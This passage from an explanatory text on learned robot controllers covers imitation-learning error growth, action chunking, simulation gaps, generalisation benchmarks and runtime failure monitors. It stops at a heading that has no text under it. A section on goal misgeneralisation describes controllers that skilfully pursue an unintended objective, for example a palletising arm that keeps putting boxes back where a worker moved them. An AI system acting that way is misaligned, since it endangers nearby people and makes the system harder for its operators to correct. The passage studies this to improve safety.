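At ten commands per second, stacking one box might take 100 steps. If the policy errs once in 1,000 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10, or a tenth of the highest possible cost. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1. The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which these values give an average of 4.7 mistakes.

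Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A policy first learns from an expert's demonstrations and then performs the task itself. The expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. These labelled situations go into the dataset, the policy trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The data then includes crooked stacks and the right way to deal with them.

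If a policy has error rate ε in the situations that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most:

u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 1, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. But if a dropped box blocks the conveyor until the end of the run, u can be close to 100, and the bound returns to about 10. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the expert can recover from mistakes. DAgger also has a practical drawback with a powerful arm, because the policy has to reach bad situations before anyone can label them.

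### The dispute over how fast errors grow

For years, researchers saw the T²ε error bound as the basic weakness of learning from demonstrations alone. Under that bound, a task twice as long could require four times as many demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that under certain conditions it requires only twice as many. If the total penalty for errors in a run has a fixed limit regardless of the run's length, a longer task needs no extra demonstrations.

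Foster and colleagues' result requires training the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the lower the probability it gave to the expert's action. The same network must control every step, and the set of policies under consideration must include one that matches the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, more demonstrations then reduce the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the run, not just at a single step. Foster and colleagues also proved that labelling the learner's own situations, as DAgger does, can't improve on this in general without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as the task got longer. They still think DAgger-like methods probably have real benefits in practice, which existing theory is too coarse to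 explain.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that results of this kind don't carry over to most robots. The earlier proofs assume that a policy can usually choose exactly the same action as the expert. That is realistic for chess moves, but a joint angle can take any value. Even an excellent robot policy may therefore count as wrong at every step, for example by outputting 41.31 degrees when the expert chose 41.30.

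Simchowitz and colleagues measured the size of errors instead and found that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is worse than T². They constructed problems in which this happens to any smooth, predictable imitator, even though the expert is also smooth and predictable and the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two machines that an imitator can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each machine's expert keeps it stable but would make the other machine unstable. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a problem, doing nothing and sending random commands both worked better over a long run than every learned policy they tried.

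Foster and colleagues show that a task's length does no harm if a policy can match the expert in a very strict sense, which is compatible with Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that a robot policy often can't. Simchowitz and colleagues also designed their problems as worst cases, and they describe several remedies. One is to collect demonstrations that are spread widely enough around the ideal path. Another is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one image and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new image. If the machine itself is unstable, however, demonstrations of the expert alone can't rule out exponential growth in error, whatever the training method.

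Almost all large robot policies now use action chunking, which means they predict several actions at a time. According to the theory in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), the error of a policy that predicts one action at a time can grow as 2^T over a task of T steps. With chunks of k actions, the growth is at most (k + 1)^(T/k). For a task of 20 steps and chunks of ten, these factors are about 1 million and 121. If the policy commands positions rather than forces, as many arms allow, the factors are much smaller, roughly T² = 400 for single actions and T²/k = 40 for chunks.

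A policy that chooses every action from an image several steps old gets the same theoretical benefit as chunking, because fewer errors had accumulated when the camera took the image. On 90 simulated tasks, single-action policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89% and delayed ones 94%. On another set of tasks chunking did better than delay, so delay doesn't fully explain why chunking helps.

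Lazzati and colleagues also traced some of the initial errors to pauses in the demonstrations. People often pause, for example to make sure they have a firm grip. In the palletising cell, a demonstrator might wait half a second for suction to build up. The image barely changes during that time, so a policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has been waiting. It gives some probability to waiting and some to lifting, and sometimes lifts too early and drops the box.

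### Corrections that make things worse

A controller that corrects its own errors can also amplify them. Suppose the gripper is one centimetre to the side of a box, and the policy has learned to remove 90% of any such error at each step. If r is the effect of a correction compared with its effect during training, then:

next error = (1 − 0.9 × r) × current error

| Effect of each correction | r | Error after one step | Error after ten steps |
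|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 0.1 cm | almost 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Two and a half times as strong | 2.5 | −1.25 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Half as strong, in the wrong direction | −0.5 | 1.45 cm | 41 cm |

A mechanic could cause the third case by fitting a lens that makes every offset look two and a half times as large. The gripper then swings from side to side, further each time, until it hits something or a limit stops it.

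Balance controllers for legged robots are especially prone to acting wrongly outside their training. A humanoid standing on the floor can correct a forward lean by pushing its foot against the ground or taking a step. If the same robot hangs from a hoist with its feet just off the floor, it has nothing to push against. Swinging a leg turns the body the opposite way, so a correction can increase the lean, and the policy then commands a stronger correction. The leg motors are powerful enough to carry the whole robot, so they can swing the legs violently when there is no weight on the feet. A tether that pulls the robot sideways whenever it steps can have a similar effect if the policy never trained with one.

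Conventional controllers can become unstable too, but engineers know their formulas and can often calculate the limits in advance. In the example above, the error shrinks as long as 0.9 × r is between 0 and 2. A network has no single correction factor, because its response changes with the situation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that a machine can become unstable under a learned policy even if it is stable by itself and under the expert's control. Executing actions in long enough chunks guarantees stability, provided the machine damps out small errors by itself.

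Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that condition on 12 simulated tasks by adding a small error to one action and tracking the resulting deviation. In most situations the trend was too weak or too uncertain to classify. Where the trend was clear, the deviation grew more often than it shrank. Letting the policy respond to a new image at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. In three of the tasks, the median growth rates would enlarge a deviation by 24% to 50% over 24 steps. This is far slower than the doubling at every step in the worst-case theory, but it means that neither the robot's mechanics nor the policy's corrections can be counted on to remove an error.

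Chunking also makes a robot slower to respond. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) uses chunks of eight actions at ten actions per second. A robot that carries out a whole chunk before using another image moves for 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new. At one metre per second, it travels 80 centimetres in that time.

### What simulation leaves out

A policy trained in simulation can learn motions that work only with the simulator's simplified friction, delays and contact.

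Friction decides how fast the palletising arm can swing a box sideways. Suppose the suction cups pull on a 15-kilogram box with 400 newtons. The box's weight takes up 147 newtons, which leaves 253 newtons pressing the cups and the cardboard together. The highest sideways acceleration before the box slips is:

friction coefficient × 253 / 15

With a friction coefficient of 0.5 in the simulator, the arm can accelerate at up to 8.4 metres per second squared without losing the box. A policy rewarded for speed may learn to accelerate at 7. If the real boxes are dusty and the coefficient is 0.3, the limit is only 5.1, and the arm throws the box. Training with randomly varied friction prevents this only if the range includes 0.3.

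Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators pause while the network computes its next action. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), π₀.₅ took 80 milliseconds to compute each chunk of actions on a real arm. In that time, a box on a conveyor moving at half a metre per second travels four centimetres. A policy trained without the delay reaches for where the box was, and its later corrections can overshoot because they are also late.

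Contact is hard to simulate because small details have large effects. A simulator may treat a box as a rigid block, while real cardboard bends and lets air leak past a robot arm's suction cups. The arm is also most likely to encounter something unexpected during contact, such as when it presses on a hand that the simulation didn't include.

Engineers can reduce these gaps by adding real data. Chen and colleagues matched their simulated camera to the real one and trained on a mix of simulated and real demonstrations, with 50 real ones per task. This lets the policy learn from real friction, delay and contact, but only for the objects and motions in the real demonstrations.

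### Doing the wrong task well

A robot can also keep its skill in a new setting but use it for the wrong purpose, unlike in most of the examples so far, where it becomes clumsy. Suppose the pallet always stood in the same corner during training, so putting boxes on the pallet and putting them in the corner earned the same reward. If a worker later moves the pallet and kneels in the corner to sweep, a robot that had learned to put boxes in the corner would carry one there smoothly and set it down on the worker, whereas a robot that had lost its skill might drop the box or stop halfway.

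Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. They trained a program to play a video game in which it earned points by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

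"Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the program wants anything. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which the program earns few points in the new setting, but its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some other objective than by a mechanism without one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats this as one kind of generalisation failure and adds an example from a simulated 3D world. A program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the program followed it.

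These demonstrations took place in games and simulations. There is less evidence from physical robots, and the closest comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained π₀.₅ on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and only one of each alternative. In one scene, the main task was to pick up the middle of three identical cups. When told to take the left cup instead, the arm touched it in only 20% of trials, and when told to take the right cup, in only 30%. In another scene, the arm failed in five of ten trials to pick up a cube that wasn't in these demonstrations, and in four of those failures it attempted the familiar task instead.

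Fang and colleagues call this a vision shortcut rather than a wrong goal. They support this by comparing the motion the policy produces with the instruction to the motion it produces without one:

new motion = motion without instruction + w × (motion with instruction − motion without instruction)

Success on the real arm rose by an average of 17 percentage points when w was set to 1.5, which increases the instruction's effect by half, and a separately trained network supplied the motion predicted without the instruction. The instruction was evidently already affecting the policy, but too weakly to outweigh the influence of the familiar scene.

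The two descriptions overlap because in both the robot skilfully does something that was right in training. The researchers moved the objects between trials, so the arm wasn't just replaying a fixed path. A stronger test would block the robot's usual way of reaching the wrong outcome and check whether it found another. The trials didn't include this test, so they show that the robot competently performed the wrong task, but not that it had a wrong goal that persists when circumstances change.

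Langosco and colleagues argue that a controller that skilfully pursues a wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that loses its skill, because the latter can cause only accidents. The difference is smaller with a heavy arm, since an accidental swing can kill. But skill can also make a robot harder to correct. If a worker pushes a box out of the corner, a skilful robot puts it back in the corner, while a clumsy one may fail to pick it up.

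### Finding the cause and the limits

Engineers can usually trace a programmed robot's mistake to a line of the program or a signal. When the arm crushes a taller box, they can find the stored height and change it without affecting anything else. Even before an accident, they can list many of the program's assumptions, such as the height of the boxes and the position of the pallet. But a loose cable can produce a fault that nobody can reproduce, and no programmer writes down every assumption.

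Engineers can reproduce a learned controller's wrong motion by saving the camera image and any random numbers the policy used, then running the network again. But they won't find a line of code that caused the motion, because it depends on an enormous number of adjustable values at once. They can change the lighting or remove an object from the image and see whether the motion changes, which may reveal that the network learned a shortcut. They usually repair the fault with more training, which risks side effects in other situations.

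Engineers also don't know where a learned controller stops being reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that demonstrations teach a policy what success looks like, but not where its behaviour starts to break down. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of training on successes alone. They train a second part of their network on failed runs to steer the robot away from actions like those in the failures.

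Testing can locate parts of the boundary, but a policy may cope with dim light and shiny boxes separately and fail when it meets both. The number of combinations grows very quickly as conditions are added. With ten conditions, such as lighting, box colour and camera angle, and five settings for each, engineers need only 50 tests if they vary one condition at a time, but almost 10 million to test every combination.

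Chen and colleagues therefore search for failures in simulation, with 128 copies of the robot running at once. Their program records whether each run failed while the robot was grasping, carrying or placing the object, and uses these records to train the policy further. The search finds many more failures than anyone could safely produce on a real arm, but only those the simulator can reproduce.

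## How well do today's learned robots cope with unfamiliar situations?

Learned controllers have improved quickly since 2025. The best ones now cope well with new lighting, new backgrounds and reworded instructions. Most still fail when an object is in a very different place or the task is new, and even moderate changes cause many failures on physical robots.

### Changing one thing at a time

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where researchers can run thousands of trials and change one condition at a time. They usually start with LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The best policies now complete 97% to 99% of runs. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes are the training scenes with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore score well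 by repeating memorised motions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on tasks altered in seven ways, one at a time. Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. Some models' success rates fell from 95% to below 30%.

Later models do much better. The table shows the percentage of altered runs that three models completed, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), which introduces NEO-VLA.

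| What changed | π₀ (2024) | π₀.₅ (2025) | NEO-VLA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Layout of objects | 68.9 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
| All variants | 53.6 | 84.4 | 89.7 |

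The highest score so far appears to be the 94.6% that *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports for a fairly small model from Microsoft. Another recent policy, in *RoboSeed* (2026), did less well. It completed 96.75% of the standard runs but only 8,027 of the 10,030 altered ones (80%).

Changes in lighting and background are easier to handle because they alter how the scene looks but not where anything appears in the image. If the camera moves, every object appears in a new place, and the policy has to produce the same motion from a different view. If the arm starts in a different pose, the correct motion changes.

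A high average doesn't show which changes a model handles badly. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) did worst with changes to lighting (53.5%) and backgrounds (55.6%), which most other models handle easily. Moving the camera also still causes many failures. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares six models on a similar benchmark for two-armed robots. Four completed 87% to 92% of the original tasks but only 19% to 30% after the camera moved. π₀.₅ did best with a moved camera, at 46%.

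### When the object moves or the task is new

Zhou and colleagues made more fundamental changes by moving objects to new places or asking for a different task with familiar objects. π₀.₅ still succeeded about 96% of the time when they changed an object's appearance or reworded the instruction, but only 21% when they moved the objects and less than 1% when they changed the task. NEO-VLA scored 3% for moved objects and 6% for new tasks. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) scored 18% and 21%, respectively.

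How far an object is from its training position matters a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object step by step, the success rates of π₀ and an older model, OpenVLA, fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π₀.₅ could still succeed up to about 0.4. The arm typically went to where the object had been in training. If the researchers removed the object altogether, the arm closed its gripper on empty air.

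A policy can score well on reworded instructions without understanding them. When Fei and colleagues gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. This is another case of shortcut learning, in which the model relied on the scene rather than the instruction.

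A newer approach does much better on new tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a general-purpose reasoning model in control of the arm. The model receives camera images, reasons in text about the next move and outputs a target pose for the gripper. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, and the model receives new images. The researchers trained an openly available model by trial and error in simulation, without any demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO's new tasks, it succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 0.75% for π₀.₅.

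The reasoning model did better than π₀.₅ on new tasks but worse on the standard LIBERO runs, completing only 74.4% of them, where π₀.₅ completes about 97%. Over LIBERO-PRO's four kinds of change, it averaged 62.1%, against 53.3% for π₀.₅. Without the new tasks, the averages work out to about 64% for the reasoning model and 71% for π₀.₅. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling the simulated arm in the same way, completed 80.6% of the standard runs at its highest reasoning effort but only 49.3% at medium effort.

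### Faulty sensors and delayed commands

A fault in the robot can also make its situation unfamiliar. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, including false position readings and late commands, each at three strengths. In 93,800 simulated runs, the models' success rates fell from 79–97% in normal conditions to 40–63% with the disturbances. π₀.₅ did best, but its success rate still fell from 97% to 63%.

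Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, leaving the models on average 33% as successful as normal. They were 39% as successful when the reading of the gripper's pose was noisy and 48% when commands arrived late. Adding irrelevant objects did the least harm, leaving them 78% as successful.

Success sometimes dropped sharply as a disturbance grew. π₀.₅ kept 67% of its normal success with slight motion blur, 36% with medium blur, and less than 1% with strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. Adding even the mildest form of distracting text to the instruction reduced two models' success almost to zero, while the other five kept 60% to 73% of theirs. One of the two was OpenVLA-OFT, the model that could do some tasks with no instruction. Perhaps the longer text was itself an unfamiliar input, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

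These results make it hard to choose a policy for a factory by its overall score. If the camera sits on a vibrating post, the policy's resistance to motion blur matters more than its average score over 22 disturbances.

### Tests on physical robots

Trials on physical robots are slow, so far fewer are run. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen and colleagues used a Franka research arm for three tasks: placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and pushing a plug into a socket with about 3 millimetres of clearance. They ran 30 trials of each task in familiar conditions and 30 in unfamiliar ones. For the unfamiliar trials, they changed the tablecloth and background, replaced even lighting with dimmer light from one side, and put the objects in random starting positions.

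| Training of π₀.₅ | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations per task | 67.8% | 52.2% |
| 100 real demonstrations per task | 78.9% | 54.4% |
| 50 real demonstrations, simulated ones and the failure search | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Doubling the demonstrations helped mostly in familiar conditions, while practising in simulation and learning from the resulting failures helped in unfamiliar ones too. Each percentage comes from 90 trials, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, and the gap between 52.2% and 54.4% may be due to chance.

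Before the failure search, the policy often nearly finished a task in unfamiliar conditions but failed at the last step. For example, the arm held the plug above the socket but slightly off centre, or pushed the cube past the dustpan. Chen and colleagues call such near-misses the dominant kind of failure under changed conditions, though they base this on watching the trials, not on a count. In the simulated practice runs, failed grasps were more common at first. After the search, the remaining failures were mostly in positions where a single camera couldn't show how far away the object was.

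Other recent tests on physical arms are even smaller. In one, NEO-VLA and π₀.₅ each attempted three tasks 20 times, with half the trials in unfamiliar set-ups. NEO-VLA succeeded 12, 17 and 13 times, and π₀.₅ succeeded 10, 14 and 13 times. In a *ΔWAM* task that involved moving ingredients, π₀.₅'s average progress fell from 0.73 to 0.10 when the researchers switched to green light, but this is at most a hint because there were only three trials per condition.

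### What failures can teach

Zheng and colleagues trained π₀.₅ only on successful runs, then tested it in simulation on three altered tasks, running each 75 times. It very rarely succeeded, but training on failures raised its success rate several-fold.

| Altered task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With corrected failures and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand an unfamiliar cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
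| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit into a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

To get the corrected failures, the researchers let the policy attempt tasks and collected the runs that failed. A motion planner, a program that calculates a path to a known goal, then worked out corrections. The method resembles DAgger, except that the corrections come from a planner rather than a person. The steering comes from the separate part of the network that learned from the uncorrected failures.

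Corrected failures account for about four-fifths of the total improvement in each task. Some of that improvement may be due to having more data, since the corrected runs were added to the successful ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested the steering separately on a physical arm that had to pick up a yellow cube from five starting positions. With ten trials per position, the arm succeeded in 25 of 50 trials without steering and 46 of 50 with it. At one position, the number of successes rose from zero to eight. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one simple task and varied only the cube's position.

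### New homes, new tasks and new robots

The American start-up Physical Intelligence, which developed the π models, has made some of the strongest claims of wide generalisation. It says that even impressive robot demonstrations usually take place in the scene where the training data was collected, or a very similar one. By contrast, π₀.₅ can control a wheeled robot with arms to clean a kitchen or bedroom that was not in its training data, though the company called the model "far from perfect".

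This is compatible with π₀.₅'s score of less than 1% on new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, where the scenes are familiar. An unfamiliar kitchen has a different appearance and layout, but cleaning it is a familiar kind of task. The version tested on LIBERO-PRO had also received further training on LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations, which may have tied its motions to particular scenes.

According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's April 2026 model can also perform tasks that never appeared in its training data. It used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data. Physical Intelligence calls these results the "first signs of compositional generalization", meaning the model recombines skills from different tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*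 reports that the company credits how the model was trained rather than the network's structure. The training instructions were much more detailed than usual and included generated images of intermediate goals.

Companies choose which tasks to show, so tests by outsiders are valuable. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to selected customers, who can train them further on their own data and run them on their own robots.

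Google DeepMind's 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz, described earlier, is mainly evidence that a policy can become dependable at a task it has trained for. The 56% success rate of Figure's humanoids in 30 homes is a more direct measure of how well a policy copes with surprises, because the homes weren't in the training data.

Tests of the reasoning models provide further evidence beyond the robot companies' own demonstrations. Tang and colleagues moved their model from simulation to a physical two-armed robot of a type it had never controlled. The robot had to lift ten different objects and push blocks into a row with a set square. The model succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, compared with 23% for a version trained only on single-arm tasks and 0% for the original model. On RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, their model scored 37.3% and π₀.₅ scored 28.0%. Tang and colleagues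 also report that robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra have beaten the best earlier policies on RoboLab and another benchmark, RoboDojo.

### Why the results differ so much

π₀.₅ scores 84% on LIBERO-Plus, 63% on LIBERO-MOR and 53% on LIBERO-PRO. All three benchmarks alter the same 40 tasks, so the differences come largely from the kind and size of the changes. A claim that a robot "handles new situations" means little unless it says what was new and by how much.

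Varied training data helps when it includes the kinds of variation the robot will meet. Liang and colleagues trained CogACT2 on tidy simulated scenes and tested it in scenes with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds, where it scored 74.0%. When the training data also included randomised scenes, it scored 95.3%. The second result is useful to a factory that knows which conditions will vary, but it is weaker evidence of how the robot will handle a condition nobody thought to include.

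Training a model further for a particular job can destroy abilities it already had. Most large policies start from a network trained on huge numbers of images and texts. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a model that kept training on image and language questions alongside its robot tasks scored 69.4% in randomised scenes, while one further trained only on robot motions scored 10.7% and lost the ability to produce valid text.

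How well a robot copes also depends on its sensors. When Fei and colleagues moved the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of runs with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8% without one. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so moving the main camera doesn't change its view. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of runs.

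Some differences between scores have no obvious explanation. *ΔWAM* lists two sets of LIBERO-Plus results for π₀, an original and a rerun, and the score for a moved camera is 13.8% in one and 61.0% in the other. Research groups use different simulator versions, camera set-ups and training data, and *From Pixels to Actions* warns against treating scores from different papers as controlled comparisons. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

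### What a success rate leaves out

All these tests measure whether the robot completed the task, or how far it got. A missed grasp and an arm swinging into the table at full speed each count as one failure. In Tang and colleagues' trials on the physical robot, a run also failed if the model needed more than 25 rounds or reasoned for too long, so an arm that stood still for too long would have received the same score as one that hit somebody.

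A policy can become more successful and more dangerous at the same time. For example, one policy might complete 80 of 100 tasks and fail the other 20 by missing a grasp, while another completes 95, misses four grasps and once swings the arm across the aisle. The second has the higher success rate, but most safety engineers would prefer the first on a heavy arm.

A robot can also move dangerously during a run that counts as a success. In the simulated coaster task in *Where Success Breaks*, a run succeeds if the block ends up nearly upright and within 2.5 centimetres of the target before time runs out, even if the arm were to strike the table on the way. In Tang and colleagues' system, the arm moves towards each target until it arrives or something blocks it, and only then does the model receive new images. This is sensible when a drawer is stuck, but if the obstacle is a person's shoulder,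 the arm has already made contact by the time the model can respond.

Most of the failures that these researchers describe are mild. The arm picks up the wrong object, reaches for an old position or stops just short of the goal. This suggests that learned controllers usually fail by making an ordinary motion in the wrong place rather than by moving wildly. That is only somewhat reassuring, because many of the people in the accident record were killed by an ordinary motion in the wrong place.

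Near-misses at the last step may involve more force than they appear to. If a plug is 4 millimetres off centre, it lands on the rim of the socket and the arm may keep pushing, but the score records only that the plug didn't go in.

Even if somebody had checked every run for dangerous motion, there would be too few trials to establish safety. By the rule from the chapter on low probabilities, 90 trials without a dangerous motion would rule out only rates above about 3 in 90, so a robot doing 60 tasks an hour could still make two dangerous motions every hour. In the LIBERO-MOR tests, each model did 13,400 simulated runs. If none of those runs had included a dangerous motion, the same robot could still make one every 74 hours or so, whereas performance level d requires at least a million hours between dangerous failures.

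With little extra work, simulated benchmarks could measure how hard a robot hits things as well as whether it succeeds. The simulator that Chen and colleagues used already calculates contact forces, and their program reads one of them to check whether the gripper is holding an object. A benchmark could use these forces to report the hardest blow in each run, along with the arm's speed when it landed. Simulated contact is too crude to show whether a blow would break a rib, so researchers would also need to test physical arms with force sensors, using padded dummies in place of people.

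## Can a robot detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation?

A robot can often detect that something is unusual, but it also misses many failures and raises many false alarms. Engineers use a program called a runtime monitor to check for likely failure while the robot's controller is running. At each step, the monitor computes a score from the robot's images, actions or internal calculations, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

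### What a monitor measures

A neural network that turns images into motions first converts each image into a list of several thousand numbers, its internal features. Similar scenes usually produce similar lists, so one kind of score is the distance between the current list and the nearest one the monitor has stored from familiar scenes. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a simple version of this score on OpenVLA. Given one altered scene and one familiar scene, it was higher for the altered one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on examples of altered scenes reached 95%, but its designers had to choose the kinds of alteration in advance.

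Another score measures how much several networks disagree. Engineers train the networks on the same data from different random starting values and compare their outputs. The networks command nearly the same motion where the data is plentiful, but elsewhere one may move the gripper left and another right. Sampling several actions from a single policy takes less computation. Both methods can mislead. Networks that learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong motion, and a policy that has learned two good ways around an obstacle will produce different actions even though either would work. Sampling also takes time. The monitors that *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared with its own needed 32 sampled actions per decision and couldn't keep up with a moving robot.

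The third common method is a probe, a small classifier that learns from past runs which internal features tend to precede failure. In its simplest form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of internal features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training labels matter a great deal. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, criticise an earlier probe called SAFE for labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the opening seconds when nothing was wrong. This could make its alarms come too early or too late. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a probe only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. Their probe is about 0.2% of the size of the policy it monitors and adds roughly a tenth of a millisecond to each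 decision.

### A new input and a failing attempt

Distance scores are designed to detect new inputs, and probes are designed to predict failed attempts. A new input and a failed attempt can each occur without the other. The palletising robot may cope well with red boxes it has never seen, but if a suction cup wears out, the robot drops the box even though the images look the same as before.

Zhu and colleagues altered the lighting, camera position, instruction and other conditions in 1,400 simulated runs. OpenVLA failed in 649 of them. Its failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout of objects changed to 77.5% when the camera moved. The trained novelty detector flagged 1,184 of the runs as new, but 580 of those succeeded, so about half of its flags would have been false alarms if they had been used to predict failure. Of the 216 runs it didn't flag, 45 failed.

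*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a more extreme case. OpenVLA had no failures in 100 simulated runs with altered colours, but failed in 43 of 100 with normal images. It's hard to see why odd colours would help, so the perfect score may not be reliable. Still, the 43 failures show that familiar images don't guarantee success.

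Novelty is still worth monitoring. A probe is also a learned program, so its predictions may be as unreliable as the policy's in situations unlike the data it was trained on. A distance score also requires no examples of failure, which are expensive to collect with a heavy arm.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold from past successful runs. Suppose the factory accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The engineers then do the following:

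1. They collect 99 successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. They record the highest score that the monitor gave during each run.
3. They sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
4. They calculate (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95, rounding up if necessary, and make the 95th number the threshold.
5. In use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds that threshold.

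The highest score from one more successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor raises an alarm only if that score lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds however the monitor computes the score.

Small samples push the threshold up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs per task, so its threshold has to be the highest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, the formula would require the 19th-lowest of only 18 scores, so no threshold taken from the data could support a 5% bound.

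The bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. The bound is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. For the set they did collect, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 9%. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this risk by collecting 400 examples and aiming for a stricter target than needed.

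### Why the guarantee weakens when conditions change

The ranking argument requires new runs to resemble the old ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and 40 of the 99 calibration runs had a highest score above 0.50. If dimmer lighting raises every score by 0.10, about 40% of successful runs will set off the alarm. A change that lowers the scores is worse on a powerful arm, because the alarm misses more failures. The guarantee is therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, which are the reason for having a monitor.

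Podolinsky and colleagues confirmed this by repeating their calibration on 14 divisions of a simulated benchmark into familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of calibrations on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The theory allows for the misses on familiar tasks because it bounds only the average false-alarm rate, which individual calibrations can exceed.

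The paper's own method sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits. This happened in four to seven of the 14 cases, depending on the target. Where the method did give a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of cases. Some of this improvement may come from leaving out the hardest cases, but getting no threshold is useful to a factory that would otherwise rely on a bad one.

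In their SAFECAST method, Rajaprakash and colleagues add runs with clutter and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate the probe. This helps if the changes the robot encounters resemble those in the added runs, but they acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

### How well monitors have done in tests

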